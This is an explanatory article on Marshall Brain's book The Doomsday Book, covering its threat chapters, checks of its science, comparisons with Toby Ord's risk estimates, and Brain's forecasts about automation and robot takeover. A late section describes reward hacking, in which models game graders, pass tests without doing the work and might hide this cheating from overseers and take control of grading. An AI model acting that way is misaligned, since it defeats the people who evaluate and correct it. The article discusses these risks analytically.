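# Marshall Brain's The Doomsday Book and its treatment of AI among human threats

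## The book, its author and how it sorts 25 threats

*The Doomsday Book: The Science Behind Humanity's Greatest Threats* is an illustrated popular-science book by Marshall Brain, the American engineer who founded the website HowStuffWorks. According to a review in Chemistry World, it covers 25 disasters in short chapters. They range from a dam failure in Montana to asteroid strikes, pandemics, mass unemployment through automation and a takeover by robots. Sterling Publishing published the hardback on 17 November 2020, in 256 pages with colour photographs. The bookseller Schweitzer catalogues it as Brain (2020), *Doomsday Book*. The e-book, Brain (2021), *The Doomsday Book*, followed on 3 August 2021.

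Brain studied electrical engineering at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and computer science at North Carolina State University, where he taught from 1986 to 1992 and later directed a programme for engineering entrepreneurs. He recalls on his home page that he started HowStuffWorks as a hobby in 1998. Discovery Communications bought it in 2007 for $250 million. He began writing about robots and jobs in 2003, and also presented *Factory Floor with Marshall Brain* on the National Geographic channel. He died in November 2024, aged 63.

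The first HowStuffWorks article was about car engines. Brain told WRAL TechWire (2022), a technology news site in North Carolina, that he wrote those early pieces for his 16-year-old self, who had struggled to find good explanations of anything. In *The Doomsday Book*, he takes the same approach to bad news. He said headlines about wars, forest fires, hypersonic missiles and packs of robotic dogs make people want to look away, but one day he decided to immerse himself in them instead. He read "like 800 articles, books, etc." for the book, an average of about 32 for each of its 25 subjects. That is about as much as a good journalist would read, but far less than a specialist would.

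Brain's stated goal was "to fully comprehend everything that could attack and/or fully destroy humanity", so the book includes threats that would harm humanity without destroying it. According to Chemistry World, a doomsday scenario in the book is any event that could cause widespread death, destruction or economic harm, so the loss of one city qualifies. Philosophers who study the end of humanity mostly use the narrower idea of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Most of Brain's 25 scenarios would fall well short of that.

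### Three parts

Brain divides the book into man-made disasters, natural disasters and "science fiction made real", according to Whitt (2023) in *Media we love*, a recommendation series on the science news site EarthSky. Whitt names 16 topics. The publisher's description of the book adds nuclear war, an attack on the power grid and the collapse of the Gulf Stream. Chemistry World adds the automation economy, in which machines do most of the work that people are now paid for, and a reader's comment on the Goodreads page for *The Doomsday Book* (Brain, 2020) adds rainforest collapse. Together, these sources identify 21 of the 25 threats, if pandemics and biological attacks share a chapter.

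| Part | Chapters that reviewers or the publisher name |
|---|---|
| Man-made disasters | Failure of the Fort Peck dam; electromagnetic pulse attack; nuclear war; runaway global warming; pandemics and biological attacks; the opioid crisis |
| Natural disasters | Asteroid strike; supervolcano; earthquake; supertsunami; coronal mass ejection; hurricane; ocean acidification; collapse of the Gulf Stream |
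| Science fiction made real | Robot takeover; alien invasion; gray goo; relativistic kill vehicle |
| Part not stated | Attack on the power grid; automation economy; rainforest collapse |

An electromagnetic pulse is a burst of energy, for instance from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, that can disable electronics over a wide area. A coronal mass ejection is an eruption from the sun that can disable power grids. Gray goo is a swarm of tiny self-copying robots that engulfs the planet, and a relativistic kill vehicle is a projectile that aliens fire at Earth at a large fraction of the speed of light.

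The book divides the threats only roughly by origin. Ocean acidification, which Whitt discusses among the natural disasters, results from burning fossil fuels, as does the runaway warming in the man-made part. Pandemics count as man-made, although most in history began when a germ passed from animals to people. The third heading has little to do with origin. The robots and the goo are as man-made as a nuclear war, since people would have to build them, but they differ from the other man-made threats because they belonged mostly to fiction in 2020.

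### How a chapter works

According to Chemistry World, Brain discusses in each chapter how likely the scenario is and how it could come about, then the science behind it, then what people could do to prevent it. Several readers on Goodreads single out the prevention sections.

The opening chapter, "Splitting the United States in Half", is the most vivid example of the first step. In Whitt's retelling, the huge earthen dam at Fort Peck Lake in Montana gives way, and the flood takes out one dam after another downstream. It washes away Kansas City and runs on to the Gulf of Mexico, destroying bridges and railway trestles and cutting the land links between the western and eastern halves of the country. Bernard Shanks, who had worked for the US Geological Survey, had already described a similar failure in a newspaper commentary that the campaign group Beyond Nuclear quoted in 2011. He warned that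 the dam's design left it open to liquefaction, in which waterlogged soil loses its stability, and that a failure could topple all five dams below it. This precedent helps Brain answer the objection that his book could serve as a manual for anyone who wants to do harm. According to Chemistry World, he replies that most if not all of the scenarios are already public, so the sensible response is to start preventing them.

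According to the publisher's one-line summary of Brain's asteroid chapter, a massive asteroid could obliterate life, as one may have killed the dinosaurs. That impact, off the coast of Mexico 66 million years ago, burned everything within about 1,000 kilometres. The subject fits Brain's pattern unusually well because astronomers can count the large objects that cross Earth's path, physicists can calculate the energy of a collision, and prevention means finding the object early and deflecting it.

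The publisher's description of Brain's book gives the pandemic scenario as a deadly virus that infects millions around the world. Covid-19 had already done that when the hardback came out in November 2020, so readers knew it could happen, and the useful part of the chapter is prevention. Whitt groups pandemics with biological attacks. The grouping makes sense for prevention, because vaccines and disease surveillance help against both, but it is less helpful for judging likelihood, because a natural outbreak and a germ engineered to kill may carry very different risks.

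The Doomsday Book gives warming, acidification and the failure of the Gulf Stream a chapter each, but these threats are hard to separate because warming makes the other two worse or shares their cause. A reader on Goodreads remarked that many of Brain's remedies come down to giving up fossil fuels.

Whitt describes the chapter on ocean acidification in the most detail. About a third of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels dissolves in the sea and forms carbonic acid, and marine life may die off in large numbers if the ocean's pH falls to 7.8. Brain later wrote about acidification in a newspaper-style column for WRAL TechWire, which Brain (2023) dates to 22 April 2022 and counts among roughly 50 from his first year there. Like the book, the column moves from scenario to science to remedy. Carbon dioxide in the air has risen from 277 parts per million in 1750 to around 420, and the sea has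 absorbed about 30% of what people have added. The sea's pH has fallen from 8.2 to 8.1 and is heading for 7.8. Because the pH scale is logarithmic, the whole fall from 8.2 to 7.8 would make the water about two and a half times as acidic. Shellfish and corals then spend more energy building weaker shells. Brain's remedies are to stop burning fossil fuels and to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

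Sometimes Brain's prevention step lists measures that he doubts anyone will take soon. In a February 2023 column on rising seas, he imagines the collapse of the Thwaites Glacier in Antarctica raising sea level by two feet and neighbouring glaciers adding ten more. In this scenario, six million people leave greater Miami, and the mortgages on their flooded houses bring down the banks. He lists countermeasures costing trillions of dollars, but puts the chance that anyone takes them soon at "approximately zero".

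### Two claims from the book, checked

Brain's method depends on the science being right, and Whitt repeats enough of it for us to test it in two places. The first is the relativistic kill vehicle. She reports that a baseball moving at half the speed of light would carry as much energy as 25 Hiroshima bombs.

The school formula for kinetic energy is ½mv². A baseball has a mass of about 0.145 kg, and half the speed of light is about 150 million metres per second, which gives 1.6 × 10¹⁵ joules. The Hiroshima bomb released about 6.3 × 10¹³ joules, equivalent to about 15 kilotons of TNT, so the ball would have the energy of about 26 such bombs. The school formula gives too low a result at such speeds. The relativistic formula, (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), or about 1.155 at half the speed of light, gives about 32 bombs. Brain's figure is therefore a little low but basically correct.

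The energy figure for the chapter's second projectile is less accurate. Whitt says a uranium rod the size of a telephone pole, "30 feet by 1 foot", would have the energy of 9 million Hiroshima bombs. At about 19 tonnes per cubic metre, a uranium rod 30 feet long and 1 foot in diameter has a mass of nearly 13 tonnes. Its kinetic energy would equal that of about 2.3 million bombs by ½mv², or about 2.8 million by the relativistic formula. The reported 9 million fits a rod with a *radius* of 1 foot, which has four times the volume. Somebody probably mixed up radius and diameter, and it may have been the reviewer. The scenario is still plausible as a catastrophe, because even the smaller figure is far more than the world's nuclear weapons could release together.

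The other claim matters more in practice. In a passage Whitt quotes, Brain writes that at least half of the oxygen in the atmosphere comes from plankton and algae, and that if acidification killed the plankton, life on land could be in serious trouble as oxygen levels fell. His figure is roughly right for the oxygen produced each year, but Brain leaves out how much oxygen the air already holds. People could burn fossil fuels at current rates for nearly 4,000 years before oxygen in the air dropped to unsafe levels, according to *Ocean Oxygen*, an article on Skeptical Science, a site that explains climate research.

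That figure allows a rough calculation for plankton. They fix something like 50 billion tonnes of carbon a year and release about 130 billion tonnes of oxygen, around four times what fossil-fuel burning consumes. If plankton stopped producing oxygen tomorrow and everything in the sea kept using it at the same rate, the same margin would still last about a thousand years. But marine animals and bacteria consume nearly all of this oxygen by eating and breaking down plankton, so without plankton they would starve and mostly stop removing oxygen from the air.

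Acidification is also unlikely to kill plankton wholesale. In PBS's *Oceans of Acid*, the oceanographer Scott Doney writes that its effects vary widely between species and even between closely related strains, and that extra carbon dioxide speeds up photosynthesis in some plankton. Oceanographers do worry about oxygen, but mainly about the oxygen dissolved in seawater. *Acidification and more*, published some years ago by UCAR, an American consortium for atmospheric research, describes models in which this oxygen falls by 1% to 7% by 2100, with much larger losses in some areas. Such losses would endanger fish long before they affected people's breathing.

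Brain makes a better case in his 2022 column, where he does not repeat the claim about the air. He mentions that plant plankton produce oxygen, but he warns of hunger, because nearly every animal in the ocean depends on plankton for food, directly or through its prey.

### Whether Brain ranks the threats

Brain does not seem to rank the threats. Chemistry World describes a discussion of likelihood in each chapter and Whitt describes the book's three parts, but neither mentions an overall ranking. The sequence of chapters does not look like one either, since the book opens with a dam failure that would wreck the middle of one country and spare the rest of the world. Whitt says that Brain "eases into" the catastrophes, which sounds more like a storyteller's choice than a risk analyst's.

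Brain did not necessarily expect every event he included in the book. Electromagnetic pulse attacks and the arrival of extraterrestrials both have chapters, but in the February 2023 column Brain calls such an attack "unlikely" and says that extraterrestrials "will not arrive".

Other popular writers do rank threats. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the astronomer Philip Plait's book on cosmic disasters, *Death from the Skies!*, has a chart near the back showing the risk of each event, the damage it would do and whether anyone could prevent it. Asteroid impact is listed as the most likely. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord made a more ambitious attempt in *The Precipice* (2020), published eight months before Brain's book. He estimated the chance that each threat would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. His 2020 figures appear below, next to the part of Brain's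 book that covers the nearest equivalent.

| Threat | Brain's part | Ord's estimate in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with humanity's | Science fiction made real (robot takeover) | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemic | Man-made | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | Man-made | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | Man-made | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemic | Man-made | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcano | Natural | 1 in 10,000 |
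| Asteroid or comet | Natural | 1 in 1,000,000 |

His total, including unforeseen threats, was 1 in 6. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours put that figure at the top of its interview with him, *#72*.

The table shows differences in risk that Brain's three-part grouping does not. Ord rates the risk from engineered pandemics at more than 300 times that from natural ones, though Brain lists the two side by side. Among the natural disasters, Ord rates the risk from a supervolcano at 100 times that from an asteroid. Asteroids rank first in Plait's chart but last in this table, partly because Plait compares them only with other events in space and partly because Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe, which is much rarer than an impact.

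Ord's numbers are one person's considered judgments, and he asked readers to trust them only to the nearest power of ten. He could base the asteroid figure on craters and telescope surveys, but he had no past cases for AI and relied on argument alone. Some critics think his AI figure is much too high. His measure also leaves out most of what Brain writes about. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) explains that Ord focuses on the worst case, though he accepts that these threats could kill billions of people without ending humanity and that such disasters are probably far likelier than extinction. The opioid crisis, which kills tens of thousands of Americans a year, would hardly register on his scale.

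The Doomsday Book explains how a given disaster would unfold and what might stop it, which a list of probabilities cannot do. But its three parts don't show which threat to worry about first, and the grouping may even mislead readers. "Science fiction made real" includes both alien invasion, which Brain himself later dismissed, and the robot takeover, the closest thing in the book to the threat Ord ranked highest.

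## How the book treats automation and a robot takeover

*The Doomsday Book* seems to give intelligent machines two chapters. Chemistry World describes one in which the automation economy puts hundreds of millions of people out of work. That figure must be worldwide, since the United States had only about 160 million workers in 2020. The other covers a robot takeover, in which intelligent machines rather than people decide what happens on Earth. Whitt places it in the science-fiction part with the alien invasion. Neither reviewer mentions both threats, so one chapter could conceivably cover them both, but that would be odd in a book whose short chapters each cover one scenario.

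In his earlier writing, Brain expected robots to start taking American jobs in large numbers around 2030 and conscious machines to appear around 2040, which puts a takeover only about ten years after the job losses begin. The Doomsday Book makes a takeover look remote by placing it under "science fiction made real", but Brain probably chose that label because readers knew the idea from films, and not because he thought it was far off.

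Neither review explains Brain's reasoning, but he had already published it at length. The *Robotic Nation FAQ* (2020) is a page of answers he wrote to readers in 2003 and 2004 and reposted a month before the hardback came out. He gave a fuller version in *The Second Intelligent Species* (2015), a short book named after his term for machines that match and then surpass human intelligence. The arguments below come from these two works, and Brain may have changed parts of them for *The Doomsday Book*.

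### Why Brain expected mass unemployment

Brain thought the main thing robots lacked was eyesight. He wrote that shops, hotels and building sites in 2015 employed people to do much the same things as in 1950, because stocking shelves, laying bricks and cleaning rooms are easy for anyone who can see. No computer of the time could look at a farm and pick out the barn, the horse and the man's hat, as a five-year-old can. He estimated that this weakness protected at least half of American jobs.

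Brain expected cheap computing to overcome robots' limitations. In the FAQ, he compares robots to chess programs, which lost to good players for decades, then beat nearly everyone once processors were fast enough. He predicted that desktop computers would match the human brain in power and memory between 2030 and 2040, and that robots would then spread as fast as the web did in the ten years after 1993.

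Brain expected truck drivers to lose their jobs first, because self-driving vehicles hardly needed vision. They navigated by radar, laser pulses and detailed scans of the road made in advance. Drivers needed wages, health insurance and sleep, so freight companies would replace them as soon as the equipment became cheap enough. He found no other work for them, because factories were automating, there were already enough people to repair the machines, and shops, restaurants and building sites were next in line for robots. He thought the drivers might riot, but that the police would suppress them and television would make them look crazy.

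Brain counts 15 million jobs at risk in the near term in retail, 10 million in manufacturing, 6 million in construction, 3 million each in fast food and teaching, 2 million in cleaning and 1 to 2 million in driving. The total is about 40 million, or a little over a quarter of all American jobs in 2015. In the FAQ, he predicts larger losses, with robots taking roughly half of US jobs within a decade or two from about 2030 and leaving some 50 million people unemployed. Half of the jobs in 2003 would have been nearly 70 million, so either he expected some people to find other work or he was rounding very roughly.

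People who kept their jobs would also suffer, because employers can push wages down when millions of desperate applicants compete for the same work. Brain illustrates the wider damage with an imaginary society of a million adults who have no welfare and almost no savings. If machines eliminate 200,000 jobs, 200,000 people become homeless and consumer spending falls by a fifth. Businesses then have fewer customers, although their machines can produce as much as before.

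Readers objected that new technology had always created new jobs. Brain replied that robots threatened half the workforce at once, whereas a burglar alarm threatened only security guards. He added that robots would also build and repair other robots, so the new industry would need few people, and that the gains from higher productivity now went mostly to the wealthy. His best reply was that earlier machines were tools that needed people to operate them, while a machine as intelligent as a person can take the operator's job too.

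The first reply is weaker than it looks. Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and about 2% in 2000, so an economy can survive job losses on nearly the scale Brain had in mind. But the American economy had a century to adjust, and there was always other work that people did better than machines. Brain thought neither would be true this time. If he was wrong about either, his forecast is much too gloomy.

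### The job forecasts against the evidence of 2026

Nobody can check the main forecast yet, because it starts around 2030. Brain also made a nearer forecast in the FAQ, where he wrote that a main wave of replacement would begin in about ten years and bring growing unemployment "that we cannot stop". American unemployment instead fell from 6.6% at the start of 2014 to 3.5% just before the pandemic.

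Studies from 2026 show a much milder change than Brain described. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total employment in those occupations. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026).

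In the Canadian study, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else, such as a weak economy, may explain part of the decline in the other two studies. Even if AI caused all of it, so far some young people are finding it harder to get a first job, whereas Brain expected employers to dismiss millions of experienced workers. He did say that losses among drivers would start as a trickle, so a defender could read the 2026 figures as that early stage, but they fit a modest, lasting change just as well.

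He also seems to have been wrong about the order in which jobs would be automated. In work from 2025, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues gave software developers and customer-service staff as examples of the workers most exposed to AI, and neither job depends much on eyesight. AI systems can now name everything in Brain's farm scene, yet shops still employ people to stack shelves. Brain wrote that a shop robot would need good vision and "decent dexterity", but he treated only vision as an obstacle. He did expect computers to take work from lawyers, accountants and doctors, but he left those professions out of his count. Brain (2023) called the abilities of ChatGPT and image generators "sometimes amazing".

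One of Brain's smaller observations has held up better. He used the word "wetware" for people who do the parts of a job that a computer cannot yet do. His example is the telephone directory service, where an operator first handled the whole call, then only listened for the name the caller wanted, and was finally replaced by the computer. A company that automates this way may not need to dismiss anyone, because it can hire fewer people as others leave. This is close to the pattern in the French figures.

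Driverless trucks arrived later than Brain expected and are spreading slowly. Aurora Innovation, an American company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request. At the end of that year, it was aiming for hundreds of driverless trucks by the end of 2026. Around two million Americans drive heavy trucks, so even if Aurora met its target, it would replace very few of them. Brain thought companies would adopt the trucks almost as soon as they existed, but he seems to have underestimated how long it takes to prove them safe on each new road.

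### Basic income as the remedy

Brain did not want to stop the robots. He wrote that if society banned them, people would be scrubbing toilets for another century. He liked the idea of a higher minimum wage and a shorter working week, but thought neither was likely. His answer was a basic income of $25,000 a year for every US citizen, whether or not they work. He feared that without it the authorities would move the unemployed into "welfare dormitories", out of sight of the rich. A basic income would also let people write, invent or start businesses. He mentioned that J. K. Rowling was living on public assistance when she wrote the first Harry Potter book.

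Paying all 319 million people in the United States would have cost about $8 trillion a year, roughly twice total federal spending at the time. In the FAQ, Brain proposed starting with $500 per person, doubling it the next year and continuing to raise it over one or two decades. He expected that people would spend the money and the economy would grow to meet the cost. When readers worried about inflation, he replied that Social Security and tax rebates had not caused much. But those payments were far smaller, and extra spending raises prices unless businesses can produce more to match. Businesses might manage that in an economy full of robots, but it would have been much harder in 2004, when he wanted to start.

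Brain suggests several ways to fund a basic income. A national fund could pay residents a yearly dividend, as Alaska's state fund already does. Basic income would gradually replace welfare and Social Security, so their budgets could go towards it. A legal maximum wage would free up money now paid to the highest earners.

Brain's most original idea is the virtual job. When a machine replaces a worker, the employer keeps the job on its books and pays the wage into a central account that funds everyone's basic income. This amounts to a tax on robots, although in the next chapter Brain finds such a tax hard to imagine. It also weakens his forecast, because an employer who has to pay the driver's wage and buy the self-driving truck saves nothing on labour, and would automate only if the truck were better in other ways. Virtual jobs might therefore slow the automation that was supposed to free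 people.

### How machines would take control

Brain thought a basic income would determine only how people lived until the second intelligent species arrived. He considered its arrival certain because the human brain shows that matter can think. He thought engineers could either copy the human brain in hardware and software or find unrelated methods, as they did with chess. He guessed that the species would arrive in 5 to 30 years.

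Brain expected progress to speed up as intelligent machines helped people build more intelligent ones, as had happened with computer chips. In the early 1970s, engineers laid out processors by hand, cutting the patterns from sheets of plastic. They then used the finished chips to run design software, which helped them make better chips, and repeated the process until a chip held billions of transistors.

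A machine equal to one person would soon surpass that person. It could draw on everything on the internet, while a person learns a tiny part of it over decades. Its owner could copy it a million times, and the hardware would get faster every year. It could also run a thousand altered versions of its own brain and keep whatever worked. Brain imagines that version 2.0 would see people as we see chimpanzees, version 3.0 as we see birds or squirrels, and version 4.0 as we see cockroaches.

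The comparison with squirrels explains why machines might stop caring about people, but not why they would take charge of them, since most of us ignore squirrels. Brain argues that the machines would be appalled by war, poverty and the ruin of the natural world, and would have "no choice but to take control" to stop the damage and repair it. This deep concern about human conduct conflicts with the indifference he describes earlier.

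### Asimov's laws and robot morality

Brain describes one version of the takeover in detail. It starts from the first of the three laws that the novelist Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Brain imagines a household robot that sees a newspaper headline about millions dying of hunger. Because the law forbids inaction, the robot has to help. It alerts other robots around the world, and together they seize banks, drug factories and ports to get food and medicine to the poor. Then they ask why anyone is building private jets while people starve, and take over much of the economy as well.

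Brain says that Asimov never seemed to write this story, but Asimov wrote something close to it in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot*. There, the computers that manage the world economy quietly take control of it because they apply the First Law to humanity as a whole.

Brain argues that even without such laws, a superintelligent robot would read all of history, law and philosophy, including the US Constitution, and conclude through reason that evil is wrong. People reach the same conclusion, but greed and envy keep them from acting on it, and a robot would have no such emotions. He expects every superintelligence to reason from the same facts to the same ethics, so none would exterminate humanity.

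Brain's argument is weakest where it assumes that a machine that knows what people value will also value it. A con artist can understand honesty without valuing it. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal the "orthogonality thesis". Brain offers little against it. He argues that a machine would not turn the universe into robots because there would be no point, but there would be a point if the machine's goal was to make robots. A machine with no emotions would lack greed, but presumably also compassion.

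Even the benevolent machines Brain imagines would leave people little freedom. They might connect every brain to a simulated world of constant pleasure, upload human minds to computers, or house everyone comfortably in an area the size of Texas, at the density of New York City. Then, with nothing left to learn, the machines would fall silent. Brain thinks this could be a happy ending, but many philosophers would count it as an existential catastrophe because people would permanently lose control of their future. Brain is also inconsistent about whether humans would survive, since earlier in the book he imagines a footnote in a future history that describes human beings as "now extinct".

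### Brain's takeover compared with misalignment

Most researchers who now warn of a takeover have a different cause in mind. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, told the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of a takeover within three years. *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, November 2026) describes the worry that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. This is a form of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend.

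Developers train a model by giving it tasks, scoring the results and adjusting the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. But the score only roughly measures what they want. For example, a model might write a program that passes every test without doing its job. If the grader does not notice, training makes that kind of cheating more likely. The fear is that a much more capable model with the same habit would hide its cheating from anyone who might correct it, and might eventually take control of the grading and the people who do it.

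Brain saw that companies have a huge financial incentive to replace human intelligence, that AI would speed up AI development, and that anyone who had one capable machine could soon have a million. His Asimov story comes closest to Christiano's concern, because the robots follow a rule literally, with a result that the rule's writers never intended. But people in that story choose the rule, and the robots do feed the hungry. When a model is trained, nobody writes down its goals, and developers may not find out what they are until the model acts on them.

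In the chapters on the rise of the machines and on their morality, a machine gets its goals only from laws that people write or from conclusions it reasons out for itself. Brain does not consider that a machine might learn to deceive the people who test it. He also ties the takeover to consciousness and vast intelligence, but a model can exploit flaws in how it is graded without being conscious or smarter than people in every way.

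This difference matters for prevention, which every chapter of *The Doomsday Book* is supposed to cover. If training produces the wrong goals, developers can try to score models more accurately, watch for cheating and delay the release of a model they do not understand. Neither reviewer says what Brain recommends for preventing a robot takeover. In 2015 he recommended nothing, because he thought nobody could prevent it and the machines would probably run the planet better than people do.

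## Reviews of the book and Brain's later lists of threats

Chemistry World and EarthSky both recommended *The Doomsday Book*, but their reviewers did little to check it, and neither compared Brain's account of robots with AI researchers' concerns. A search found no reviews in Publishers Weekly or Library Journal, two magazines that American booksellers and librarians use to choose books.

The Chemistry World reviewer, apparently writing around the start of 2021, thought Brain had done the job "brilliantly" and took the many scenarios as proof of extensive research. But the book's breadth doesn't make it accurate, and Whitt quoted Brain's mistaken warning about plankton and the oxygen in the air without questioning it.

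The reviewer thought it partly fair to worry that the book could serve as a manual, but accepted Brain's reply that the scenarios are already public. That reply seems right for this book, which covers 25 scenarios in 256 illustrated pages. About ten pages per scenario is too little to help a capable attacker. The same reply would be a poor defence of a more technical book, because gathering scattered facts about a dangerous germ in one place can help an attacker even if every fact is public.

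The reviewer also felt "discouraged or despondent" when reading about runaway climate change and the automation economy, and advised anxious people to avoid the book. Writing in 2021, the reviewer called both threats visible and tangible, and so put job losses from automation in the same class as climate change. The review does not mention the robot takeover.

Whitt, an editor at EarthSky, recommended the book on 14 May 2023 and mentioned the robot takeover only in a list with alien invasion and gray goo. Her favourite topic was the relativistic kill vehicle, and she checked whether Voyager 1 could be one for another planet, but at about 10 miles per second it is far too slow. She found the chapter on ocean acidification "especially prescient" because sea-surface temperatures had just reached record highs. Carbon dioxide causes both ocean warming and acidification, but warming is not evidence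 of acidification.

When Whitt wrote the review, ChatGPT had been public for more than five months. Later that month, the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a statement in which hundreds of AI researchers and executives compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Whitt might have written more about the robots after that statement.

Brain also promoted the book in interviews. *Marshall Brain on entrepreneurship and facing existential risk* (Frey, 2021), an episode of the Futurati Podcast, introduced it as a book on existential risk, although only some of the chapters fit that description. Brain gave another interview to WRAL TechWire, which also published his column, so neither interview counts as an independent opinion of the book.

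### A year of columns, mostly about climate

Brain (2023) listed the columns he had written for WRAL TechWire between March 2022 and February 2023. The list has 48 entries, but a column about a nuclear attack on New York appears twice. Judging by the titles, 25 of the 47 columns are about climate change, 4 are about AI or robots, and 18 are about other subjects, such as guns, overfishing and space aliens.

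All four columns on AI and robots appeared on or after 23 December 2022 and are among the last ten on the list. Brain had been writing about robots since 2003, but he seems to have left them out of the column for its first nine months and started covering them within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

Brain picked ten columns as his favourites, eight about climate change, one about gun laws and one about the water that California's almond trees use. None of the four was among them. He was proudest of a talk urging North Carolina State University to become "perfectly green". According to the site's editor, readers' favourite was the piece about the nuclear attack on New York.

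### The five threats of September 2022

In a column of 30 September 2022, Brain asked which threats could wipe humanity out or send a few survivors back to the Stone Age. This is a much stricter test than the book's, and it is close to the usual idea of existential risk. He listed nuclear war, supervolcanoes, asteroids, another pandemic and climate change, but not AI.

All five of his disasters lead to hunger. Smoke from burning cities, sulphur from a volcano or debris from an asteroid blocks the sun, and crops fail around the world. A pandemic that kills 100 times as many people as Covid-19 wrecks the economy, and people starve. Climate change ruins harvests through heat, drought and flood. A robot takeover does not lead to hunger in this way, which may be one reason Brain left it out.

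Brain exaggerates in places. He writes that about 100 small nuclear weapons could plunge the planet into a deep freeze, but climate modellers who studied a war of that size expected one or two degrees of cooling, which would still damage harvests badly. He also writes that the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was perhaps 25 miles wide. Four months later he put it at 6 miles, which is about right.

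Brain does not rank the five threats, but he says that only climate change has already begun. He calls climate change and nuclear war "strictly human problems" that better leaders could solve, a description that would also fit AI.

Brain's five threats are the ones in the earlier table that Toby Ord put at 1 in 1,000 or less, since Brain's pandemic is a natural one. Ord's estimates for the five add up to about 1 in 450. Brain left out the two threats that Ord considered most dangerous, AI and engineered pandemics. Ord put the risk from AI at 1 in 10, and even a tenth of that would be higher than the risk from all five combined.

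### Doomsday Bingo

Brain added AI to his list of threats in January 2023, when he drew up a bingo card of 24 disasters that might happen that year, with a free square in the centre. He would mark off each disaster that happened. Five marks in a line would mean a very bad year, and two or more lines would probably mean that civilisation was about to collapse.

Square 9 was the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. Square 10 was mass layoffs due to ChatGPT or a descendant of it. Brain said most pundits had expected AGI in 10 or 20 years, but ChatGPT had made some of them think it was much closer. He said writers, software developers and teachers might lose their jobs. In his older forecast, most of the early losses fell on drivers, shop staff, builders and factory workers.

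The rules for these two squares are vague. An AGI had to declare itself at least as smart as the average person, but Brain also said he would mark the square if AI became sentient. Intelligence and sentience are different, and a chatbot can claim either without having it. The layoffs only had to be "significant", while a heat wave had to kill more than 2,000 people and wildfires had to burn at least 10 million acres.

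Each square also counts the same, whether the event is Russia using a nuclear bomb or 10,000 Americans losing their water supply. The card is a way to track bad news rather than an estimate of risk.

That November, Brain marked seven squares in *Doomsday Bingo in review* (2023): floods, a city without drinking water, a terrorist attack, 1.5°C of global warming, earthquakes, wildfires and, as the wild card, the war in Gaza. In the bottom row of five, only a civil war in the United States was unmarked. Brain called this "too close for comfort".

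He was generous with some of the marks. The square for water required an American town or city, but he marked it for Montevideo, Uruguay. He marked the 1.5°C square because individual months had passed that level, though he admitted that some people would say the Earth had not officially done so. The card's layout also made a completed line more likely. Seven marks scattered at random would complete a line only about 1.7% of the time, but Brain had put earthquakes, wildfires and the wild card, all fairly likely in any year, in the same row.

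He marked neither AI square. He thought ChatGPT was on its way to causing major layoffs, but his evidence was a Washington Post article about writers who had lost their work to chatbots, some of whom now walked dogs or repaired air conditioners. Those losses were real, but a few cases can't show how common such losses were.

Brain (2024) replaced much of the list in *Let's play Doomsday Bingo for 2024*. The table tracks the five threats from September 2022, plus AI, across the two cards.

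| Threat | Five threats, 2022 | 2023 card | 2024 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Squares 1 and 2 | Square 8 |
| Climate change | Yes | About ten squares | About ten squares |
| Pandemic | Yes | Square 16 | No |
| Asteroid | Yes | Square 17 | No |
| Supervolcano | Yes | No | No |
| AGI | No | Square 9 | Square 19 |
| Job losses from AI | No | Square 10 | Square 18 |

By 2024, Brain had dropped three of the five threats that he had thought could end civilisation, and had added a housing crisis, election chaos and plastic pollution. These changes suit a game that lasts one year, because rents are much more likely to rise in that time than a supervolcano is to erupt. The order of the squares also follows the news, with Russia's nuclear threats first on the 2023 card and record heat first on the 2024 card. The AI squares' move from 9 and 10 to 18 and 19 therefore probably does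 not mean that Brain was less worried about AI.

Brain's evidence for job losses in 2024 was weak. He quoted a headline that Google planned to cut 30,000 jobs because of AI, then supposed that Meta and Intel might do the same, bringing the total close to 100,000. The 30,000 figure was probably the size of an advertising sales unit that Google was reportedly reorganising, not the number of people it planned to dismiss.

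Brain then asked whether AI would cause a million layoffs in 2024, and suggested checking the number of full-time workers in the United States a year later. That would not have settled the question, because American employers lay off more than a million people in a typical month, and an extra million over a year could easily be hidden by normal fluctuations. A better test would compare jobs that AI can do with similar jobs that it cannot, as economists have done since.

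Brain's only comments on AGI were that its effects would be "profound and unpredictable" and that it might come in 2024 or take another decade or more. He died in November 2024.

### Brain's columns about AI

Brain was much more cheerful about AI when he wrote about it as a product. The headline of his 23 December 2022 column called a household robot "the greatest consumer product of all time", and in January 2023 he gave readers 20 examples of how to make ChatGPT useful.

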